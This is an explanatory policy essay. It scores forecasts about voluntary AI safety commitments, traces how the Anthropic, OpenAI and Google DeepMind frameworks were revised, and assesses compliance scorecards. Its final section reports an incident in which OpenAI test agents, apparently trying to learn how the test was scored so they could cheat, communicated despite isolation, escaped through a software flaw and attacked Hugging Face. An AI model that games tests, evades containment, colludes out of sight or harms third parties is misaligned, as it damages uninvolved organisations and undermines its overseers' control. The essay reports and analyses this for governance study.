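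Parts of the post are easier to score. Only Anthropic had a policy at the time, and Hubinger thought other companies might follow under enough pressure. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Hubinger also wrote that companies could test reliably for dangerous capabilities if they worked carefully. The AI researcher David Krueger objected in November 2023 that people keep finding new and unpredictable ways to draw abilities out of a model, and Hubinger conceded that his statement was probably too strong. Anthropic's later account of its ambiguous tests supports Krueger's objection, at least on how unreliable the tests would be.

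Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in AI training, replied to Hubinger on the day of the post. Aguirre argued that the competitive pressures already driving the race would discourage a company from pausing on its own and, if it did pause, push it to resume as soon as possible. His argument is close to the erosion prediction, and he made it more than two years before Anthropic gave up its promise and cited its competitors.

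Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2023), went further on 25 October in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. METR's proposal included an exception that let a careful company continue with a dangerous model if it feared that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead. Campos called this a "white knight clause" and said that it "kills commitments", because every company thinks it is one of the good ones. Anthropic's first policy contained only a weaker version of the clause. In 2026 the company rewrote the policy rather than simply invoking an exception, so Campos's reasoning was right, but he did not quite predict the mechanism.

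Campos also complained that the policies used words such as "unlikely" without saying whether they meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. This slightly weakens the learning explanation. Anthropic may have learned from experience that its thresholds were ambiguous, but at least one critic had told it something similar within weeks of the first version.

Both camps can claim partial success on the law. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of such policies, expected voluntary ones to make effective regulation more likely. Campos expected companies to push for a weak version in law, and policymakers to accept it because they would struggle to tell it from a strong one. California's SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers, as supporters had hoped, but left out a pause commitment, as Campos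 had feared. Hubinger replied to Campos that a modest rule would make a stronger one easier to pass later, but one statute is too little evidence to settle that.

According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Oliver Habryka, who doubted this, set up a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Bettors in *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them* traded on whether those commitments would delay the company's more powerful systems for at least a month. The price was 21% at one point, later 11%, and about zero by April 2026.

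This is a poor result for Hubinger, though less conclusive than it looks. A company that finishes its security work in time never has to pause, so the absence of a pause does not show the promise was empty. Habryka also said the answer would be "No" if Anthropic replaced its commitments with others that were not clearly stricter. A "No" could therefore mean either that Anthropic kept its promise in time or that it dropped it.

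By early 2025 some people who had been sympathetic were less hopeful. In the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, one reader saw no likely path to a "reasonable" policy at 80% of companies if AI advanced quickly, and doubted that regulation would make such policies last. California's statute came later that year, but "reasonable" is too vague to score. On 29 November 2025 Mikhail Samin published *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought the post gave Samin a good claim to have predicted the revision, but its title doesn't mention a particular event.

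Mowshowitz made a forecast that is easier to check because it specified what would prove it wrong. In April 2026 Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to keep releasing models regardless of the safeguards available, unless the risk was obviously terrible, and promised to admit error publicly if the company paused for an extended period and the pause hurt it significantly.

### Forecasts about licences and capture

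The government-failure forecasts of 2023 were mostly a reaction to calls for licensing, such as Altman's. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed the theory of bootleggers and Baptists and predicted that the bootleggers would win. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported in June that he expected them to gain regulatory capture, protection from competition and a cartel. In July, Fortune (2023) quoted his view that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel", in which an AI business would need fleets of lawyers.

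Andreessen's forecast failed. By early December 2026 Congress had created no licensing agency, and large companies had fought the California bill that came closest to imposing heavy duties on them. He may still have been right about what some companies wanted, since a company could oppose that bill while wanting a different one that would mainly burden newcomers.

Other warnings were conditional. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, thought that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably concentrate power. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, from AI as Normal Technology, made the related claim that restricting advanced AI to licensed companies benefits only the incumbents. Since the United States did not adopt such a system, neither warning has been tested. Even if a licensing law had proved them right, they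 would have counted as little more than a single forecast, because both made the same argument in the same summer.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who supported licensing, admitted in Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) that smaller companies might struggle to comply. He said there was a way to solve this but did not offer one. Microsoft proposed to license only the small number of very advanced models. SB 53's revenue threshold limits its reach in a similar way, though it is not a licensing law.

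In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball forecast that such limits would fail if legislators based them on a model's properties, because today's frontier models will soon be ordinary and a fixed threshold would eventually cover small firms that might not be able to comply. Ball suggested regulating the company as a whole, and preferred competing private bodies with government oversight to a central regulator. The revenue test in SB 53 partly addresses this objection, but the state has not yet begun its yearly reviews of the definitions, so it is too early to score the forecast.

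Some forecasts of government failure were so loosely worded that almost no outcome could have contradicted them. In *The AI power paradox*, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman (2023) wrote that AI's complexity and speed would make it almost impossible for governments to make relevant rules at a reasonable pace. Whether SB 53 contradicts that forecast depends on whether one thinks two years was a reasonable time to wait for it. The R Street Institute wrote more recently that capture "may be a rational strategy" for large AI companies, which would remain true even if none of them tried it. TIME's article included a clearer forecast, that US action on AI would come from agencies, courts and the states. The executive orders and California's statute largely bear that out, but the forecast doesn't follow from either theory.

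### The scorecard and its gaps

| Date | Forecast | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Andreessen, in SiliconANGLE: large companies will win capture and a cartel. | Failed |
| July 2023 | Howard: strict licensing will probably concentrate power. | Untested |
| 2023 | TIME: the action will be in agencies, courts and states. | Borne out |
| 2023 | Bremmer and Suleyman: governments can hardly make relevant rules at a reasonable pace. | Too vague |
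| September 2023 | METR: voluntary commitments will not adequately contain the risks. | Too vague |
| October 2023 | Hubinger: other companies may publish similar policies. | Borne out |
| October 2023 | Hubinger, as Mowshowitz reports: there is a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments will force a pause. | Failed |
| October 2023 | Aguirre, replying to Hubinger: competition will press on any company that pauses alone. | Borne out |
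| October 2023 | Christiano: voluntary policies will make effective regulation more likely. | Partly borne out |
| October 2023 | Campos: an exception for dangerous rivals will kill commitments. | Borne out in substance |
| October 2023 | Campos: policymakers will probably accept a weak version. | Partly borne out |
| November 2023 | Krueger, replying to Hubinger: tests for dangerous capabilities are not reliable. | Borne out |
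| Early 2025 | A reader of *RSPs are pauses done right*: most companies are unlikely to have reasonable policies soon. | Too vague |
| April 2025 | Ball: fixed thresholds will come to cover small firms. | Too early |
| April 2026 | Mowshowitz: Anthropic will not make a long and costly pause. | Too early |

On this list, people who expected competition to erode voluntary promises did better than people who expected a licensing cartel. That is some evidence for the erosion prediction, but the list is far from a random sample. Most of the forecasts about companies come from online forums where many readers worry about AI, and they concern Anthropic because it published a policy first. Critics could not make the same kind of forecast about a company that had promised nothing. Most of the forecasts about government depended on a kind of law that never passed.

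Correct forecasts are also more likely to be remembered. People search for old predictions after something has happened, and they are more eager to find their own successes than their mistakes. Failed predictions tend to resurface only when an opponent finds them, as Mowshowitz did with Hubinger's.

Prediction markets should be less selective, because they record a price before anyone knows the answer, but those on AI policy can have very few traders. The market on Anthropic's commitments had 29. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, which was about a pause for safety reasons before 2027, had three traders and stood at 25%.

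None of these forecasts covers the revocation of Biden's order or the renaming of the safety institutes, the clearest tests of the reversal prediction. Someone may well have predicted both, but without a dated forecast, a claim that they were predicted deserves the same suspicion of hindsight as Yudkowsky's unwritten prediction about Anthropic.

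## Comparing successive texts of company safety frameworks

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023 and keeps the old versions online, so anyone can compare them clause by clause. A change is stricter if it could require the company to do more, disclose more or wait longer, and looser if it could reduce what the company must do. If the company's duties stay the same, the change is a rewording. Companies' own descriptions of their changes are a poor guide, because a change that a company calls minor can matter a great deal later.

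### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and theft, for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The policy left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it explained that safeguards had been hard to specify for models still several generations away.

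The levels mattered because Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build larger models outpaced its ability to provide the matching safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces this passage from an old online argument in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic scolded a critic for missing it.

According to GovAI, the policy also meant that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it. This exception would not have covered an ordinary competitor with a lax safety team.

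### Three revisions before the rewrite

Version 2.0 (October 2024) widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The exception no longer required the rival to be a bad actor or catastrophe to be imminent. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

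The wider exception was the most important change in version 2.0 for the erosion prediction, but it is not among the eleven "most notable" changes from October 2024 described in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0. According to the same changelog, Anthropic was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so someone who read only the changelog would have thought the commitment was as firm as before.

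Other changes in version 2.0 tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. It also had to make a positive case that a model was well short of the thresholds, instead of only running specified tests. But it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help now prompted only further tests, where before it had automatically triggered stronger safeguards.

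In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Hubinger had cited that promise in 2023 as evidence that the policy had real force. Anthropic reasonably explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, but the promise would have mattered two months later, when the company first applied ASL-3 safeguards.

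Version 2.2 followed in May 2025, the same month as those safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats Anthropic had to protect its models against, and the new version extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that biological weapons were more likely to result from a method for bypassing the public version's safeguards than from theft. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, writes more bluntly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some staff had believed the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access, and that he thought this would have been unrealistic in the time available.

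### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 has no such rule. It divides safeguards into two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and one for what it recommends to the whole industry.

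The columns can differ greatly. For a model that could help skilled teams create new biological weapons, Anthropic promises to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to send policymakers recommendations. Under the industry column, developers would need a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably misuse or steal the model. Making that argument would probably require Security Level 4 (SL4), a RAND Corporation standard meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic had previously presented this level of security as its own obligation.

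GovAI noticed that the starting point had also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Under the new one, it begins with more modest safeguards and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is normal, the new policy therefore leaves Anthropic with weaker safeguards than the old one did.

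Anthropic also removed an intermediate threshold for AI research, which covered a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, though Anthropic (2026) admitted in the policy's online update log that ruling it out with confidence was increasingly difficult. The company removed the threshold two weeks later. In the meantime it had still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so in this instance the public got much of what the rule was meant to provide.

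The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining whether the benefits justify it. These reports cover some models that the company uses only internally, which older public assessments often left out. If Anthropic wants to argue that its model adds little to the danger rivals already pose, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing the board. But the policy requires outside review only if a model crosses the highest AI research threshold and Anthropic has redacted important information from the public report.

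A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them public goals that it will grade itself against, and "not hard commitments". Karnofsky argued that a goal within reach motivates people better than an impossible one, much as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives this some support, reporting that the company finished one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. But a company that chooses goals it expects to reach will usually reach them, whereas the old policy started from how much protection the danger called for.

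An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its leading rivals can make such an argument, it will delay development until it can too. If a single rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay development.

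These promises do not cover a close race against careless rivals, so the appendix requires no delay in the situation where the 2013 model of an AI race predicts the least care and the greatest chance of disaster. The other promises depend on evidence about rivals' secret models that Anthropic will rarely have. Karnofsky himself thought that this part of the policy had small benefits and small drawbacks.

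### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, the company said it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This changed only the wording, since nothing had forbidden a pause. Version 3.2 did tighten the policy, by letting the Trust demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer.

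According to the online log, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold in version 3.0 applied to a model that could significantly help a moderately resourced team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 requires only damage comparable to that of COVID-19, which brings more weapons within the threshold. But the model must now be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists, rather than just provide significant help. Whether the threshold is easier or harder to reach depends on which condition a real model would meet first.

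Version 3.4, of July 2026, is the clearest case of a definition that the company had to repair repeatedly. In February, the AI research threshold had applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, illustrates this doubling with an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold, and two years of progress in one would be a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. The July text also excludes a case that an outsider might well have counted. If other sources of progress dried up, so that the yearly gain without AI's help was only threefold, AI tools that restored it to ninefold would have doubled the pace of progress. The threshold would still not be met, because progress would be no faster than it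 used to be. Anthropic excluded this case because it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not indicate.

The same version reduced the number of people who can check the company from inside. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could see the full Risk Reports. Now Anthropic must show the full reports to at least 200 employees and give the rest a version with minimal redactions. In exchange, it must tell the public, at least in general terms, whenever it removes something from the published report.

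### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

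OpenAI's revision of April 2025 still required safeguards before the release of a dangerous model, and during development too for the most dangerous kind. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, leaving it to its ordinary usage rules, and began tracking AI that could improve itself. It also added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. That last condition narrows the clause, although OpenAI itself would decide whether the conditions were met.

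Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The February 2025 version recommended a security level for each and included a plan for models that might deceive their developers. It also said that the company's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025 the company added a critical capability level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also tightened the framework by extending its safety reviews to some large internal uses of AI for research.

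| Version | Stricter | Looser | Reworded or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | AI research threshold; positive case that models are safe | Wider exception for rivals; less frequent tests | "ASL" now means safeguards, not models |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | AI research threshold split in two |
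| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | None | Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | None |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports; Roadmap | Pause commitment dropped; SL4 becomes a recommendation | Arguments for safety replace lists of future safeguards |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | None | None | Freedom to pause stated; research threshold clarified |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can demand outside review | None | None |
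| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | None | None | Weapons threshold covers lesser disasters but demands more skill |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Redactions disclosed | Fewer staff see full reports | Research threshold redefined |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Self-improvement tracked | Clause on rivals; persuasion dropped | Simpler risk levels |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Security level for each danger; plan for deceptive models | Adoption may depend on other developers | None |
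| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Manipulation added; some internal uses reviewed | None | None |

Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies published texts that made some of their safeguards depend on their rivals' behaviour, as one would expect if the erosion prediction were right. The three cases are not independent confirmations, because the companies read one another's policies and Anthropic had hoped that others would copy its own.

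### Competition or experience

The third explanation for these changes, learning from experience, accounts for much of the record. Anthropic tightened some rules as it loosened others. It found that testing every three months led to rushed tests, and that nobody could write a sensible list of safeguards for models several years away. It dropped such lists even from its recommendations for the industry, where it had nothing to gain commercially. The repeated revisions to the AI research threshold also look like honest attempts to define something that is hard to define.

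Learning explains the end of the pause commitment much less well. If Anthropic had discovered that very capable models did not need protection from state-level theft, it would presumably have deleted the requirement. Instead, it kept SL4 as something every frontier company should probably have, and stopped promising to reach it alone. Its opinion of what safety requires had hardly changed, but it had become less willing to bear the burden of safety measures while others did not, which is the mechanism behind the erosion prediction.

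Anthropic's text supports this reading. The company attributes the new structure to a "collective action problem", in which developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" if a careful company stopped. It says this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic loosened its promise because it expected pressure from rivals, before any particular rival had forced it to.

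For Karnofsky, the revision was "first and foremost" a matter of correcting design flaws. He did not regard the AI race as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. This point does little to rebut the claim that competition weakened the promise, because in the 2013 model, too, the weaker firm takes advantage of any caution by the stronger one. It is better evidence against the hope that a single company's restraint would spread.

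Another argument for the rewrite is that some of the old requirements were impossible to meet. Anthropic cites RAND's view that the security level above SL4 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But a company with no competitors could wait until an impossible requirement became possible to meet. Karnofsky considered waiting and rejected it, since the wait might last years and a pause by one company would probably look like a false alarm. A company has to weaken an impossible promise only if waiting would be too damaging, and waiting is damaging in large part because of rivals.

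The timing of the changes is suggestive but weaker evidence. In March 2025, May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic dropped or narrowed requirements shortly before they would have applied. A company might do this to remove obstacles, or because it learned what a requirement involved only when it first tried to meet it. Karnofsky had been pushing for the 2026 rewrite since February 2025, so it was not a sudden reaction to Opus 4.6.

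Most of the stricter requirements still in force in 2026 concern disclosure and oversight, which take some effort and can embarrass a company but delay it little. The main exception is the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections, which take continual work to run and block some legitimate customers by mistake. The thresholds added in 2024 and 2025 could have forced a delay until version 3.0 removed that consequence.

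Karnofsky argued that the old policy discouraged honesty. If declaring a model dangerous would have forced Anthropic to stop, its staff were under enormous pressure to find that the model was not dangerous, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure. If he was right, removing the penalty should have made Anthropic more willing to admit that it had crossed a threshold.

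Anthropic did admit this nine months later, when it stated in an amendment to its share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company's own assessment of the day before had found that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, so it had declared the danger early. This fits Karnofsky's account well. Fear of lawsuits could also explain the admission, because a company selling shares to the public can be sued for leaving a known risk out of its prospectus.

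Karnofsky wrote that under the old policy, a declaration of this kind would have required a pause or slowdown. Under the new one, it triggered company plans for monitoring, security research and testing. The threshold became easier to report partly because the consequences were much smaller.

Future texts could separate the two explanations better. If competition was the reason for the change, Anthropic should restore a firm promise to stop once a law binds every frontier company to the same limits or the main rivals adopt them voluntarily. Its appendix says it would do so in some cases. If the real problem was that thresholds fixed in advance do not work, Anthropic should keep avoiding them even then. A wide lead over competitors would be another test. Mowshowitz thought in April 2026 that Anthropic was arguably already ahead, which counts slightly against the erosion prediction, since a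 leader should find its promises easier to keep. But the lead was narrow by Karnofsky's account, and in the racing models a narrow lead gives no protection.

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help persuade governments to act, and it blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" when they did not. If Anthropic is right, government failure contributed to the erosion of its framework by leaving the company to bear alone a burden that it had expected the law to spread across the industry. GovAI replied that a company with this view should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic had done.

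### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many critics of the rewrite did not want Anthropic to keep the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who had set up the prediction market on whether it would force a pause, called that policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he thought the company should never have published it and should answer for having done so. He recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some, he said, told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

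Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argued that commitments exist for times when they are hard to keep. He said Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about AI, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider stricter rules. Drake Thomas of Anthropic conceded part of this, writing that the early texts were deeply ambiguous about what a commitment was, but that many employees, himself included, had shown poor judgement by presenting the commitments as much firmer than they proved to be.

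The two writers at GovAI came to the opposite overall view, though their initial reaction was "rather negative". They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception for rivals when the time came, which would tempt it to play down the danger its own models added. Or it could openly drop the promise and disclose more instead, which they preferred. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they had doubted that it would ever pause. They also regretted that it had not made more unilateral promises, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

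GovAI correctly argues that the old commitments were always conditional. But the old condition was that a rival had already passed the threshold or was about to. As Mowshowitz observed, Anthropic is now prepared to pass it first, which neither the 2023 exception nor the wider 2024 one allowed. The critics are therefore more convincing about what changed in the pause commitment, while GovAI makes a good case that retreating openly was better than retreating quietly.

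The dispute also illustrates unequal information, because people outside Anthropic could read the whole policy and still not know how firmly the company meant it. Some took jobs there or withheld criticism partly because of how they interpreted it. Habryka has since objected to Anthropic staff calling the duties in version 3.0 "commitments" and would prefer "intending".

### Where text and conduct part ways

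A company can fall short of its safety framework without changing the text, so comparing successive texts would not reveal the lapse. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It reported these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk.

Companies can also act more strictly than their frameworks require. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 without being sure that its model needed them, and GovAI found that the 2026 rewrite lowered none of the protections already in place. A company can pause without having committed to do so, as Anthropic did when it held back the general release of new frontier models in late November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

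The hardest cases are those where a company follows its text but only insiders can tell whether it has judged the facts correctly. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report estimated that the company's AI progress had accelerated by less than the factor of two that the threshold requires. According to Zinner, METR read the unredacted version and calculated from the report's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not. Anthropic withheld some of the forecasts needed to judge this, saying they could help other AI developers move faster.

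## Measuring what companies did against what they promised

Researchers usually measure whether AI companies keep their promises by breaking each promise into smaller questions and scoring the answers. The scores cover many companies but depend largely on what the companies choose to publish. Cases where a company held back to its own disadvantage, or harmed people outside it, are harder to compare but are better evidence of how much care it takes.

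### Scores for the White House promises

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models, protecting their weights from theft and labelling AI-generated images. Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They judged each of the 16 companies using only what it had published about itself before the end of 2024.

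The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92%, but many earned those points because they made no audio or images. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies scored at most two points out of three, so the average cannot exceed 21%.

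Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government. This fits the underprovision prediction, since companies did more of what helps them make money. Security is a poor test of that prediction, because a company with good defences has a reason not to describe them. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws are a better test, because they work only if people know about them, so a company gains nothing by keeping them secret. Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on that commitment.

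A company could score low without breaking a promise. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company with weaker models could argue that the promises did not yet apply to it. A company could also earn a point while working against the promise's aim. Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. Because nobody scored the companies before they signed, it is impossible to tell whether the promises changed their behaviour.

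### What agreement between scorers shows

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Since slightly more than half of the final answers were "yes", two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect. The whole team then discussed each disagreement and settled on a final answer.

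On average, the two scorers disagreed on seven of each company's 30 indicators. OpenAI's lead of one indicator over Anthropic is therefore meaningless, but its lead of 21 over Apple is almost certainly real.

Agreement between two people shows that they read the evidence the same way, but the evidence may still be false. For example, both can record that a company describes a strict security programme without knowing whether its staff follow it.

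### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. Seven reviewers graded nine companies from A+ to F in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute is also an advocate, and in 2023 it called for a pause in AI training. The table shows the five companies that had published safety frameworks.

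| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

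The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France, received overall grades of D− or F. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had both signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which included a promise to publish a safety framework, but neither had published one two years later. METR's count of twelve frameworks in December 2025 suggests that most signatories did publish one. But the index's reviewers considered the thresholds in xAI's published framework effectively non-binding, because it gave nobody clear authority to make decisions.

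The three leading companies got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, meaning their preparations for AI that could match or surpass humans. The overall grade is a simple average of the six areas, so sharing information counts as much as existential safety. Companies also get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey. xAI did not answer it this time and fell from fourth place to seventh, though the reviewers had more serious complaints, including reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

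The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it can calculate how far they agreed. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud, 0.88 to 0.87 on a scale with a maximum of 4.3, is therefore no basis for choosing between them. The institute also acknowledges that it has to assume official company reports are truthful and cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights.

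According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all weakened their promises to pause. Meta is a new case supporting the prediction that such promises would erode. For the other three, the institute's reviewers read the same frameworks as everyone else, so their assessment adds little independent evidence.

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, partly because it tested for the widest range of dangers. Five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, one of OpenAI's tests caused the best-documented harm to outsiders in the record.

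### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing how well its models could attack software. It switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using them for this, to measure the most the models could do. The test involved tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that can take actions on their own, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three researchers at METR and Redwood Research, reported these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

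Hugging Face had no part in the test, so its losses are a textbook externality. The company found that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with its public models, The Record reported. Five of the datasets belonged to customers, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Security staff had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. When they tried to use commercial AI models to help, the models' safety filters blocked the work, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Other AI companies' precautions against hackers therefore added to Hugging Face's losses.

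OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for $100 million in computing resources to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

OpenAI bore some of the losses itself. It imposed strict controls on its own systems "at the cost of research velocity". It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) expected its handling of the incident to affect the initial share price. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, OpenAI will bear more of the losses. Shavell's problem of injurers who cannot pay hardly arises here, because OpenAI could easily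 afford losses of this size, but it would arise in a much larger disaster.

The break-in alone is weak evidence for the underprovision prediction, because careful companies have accidents too. OpenAI had restricted the agents' network access, and they escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. The lack of supervision is stronger evidence. Agents that OpenAI believed were isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. OpenAI had to remove the filters to measure the models' abilities, but watching the agents more closely would not have interfered with that measurement. The company concluded that it needed to monitor internal tests better.

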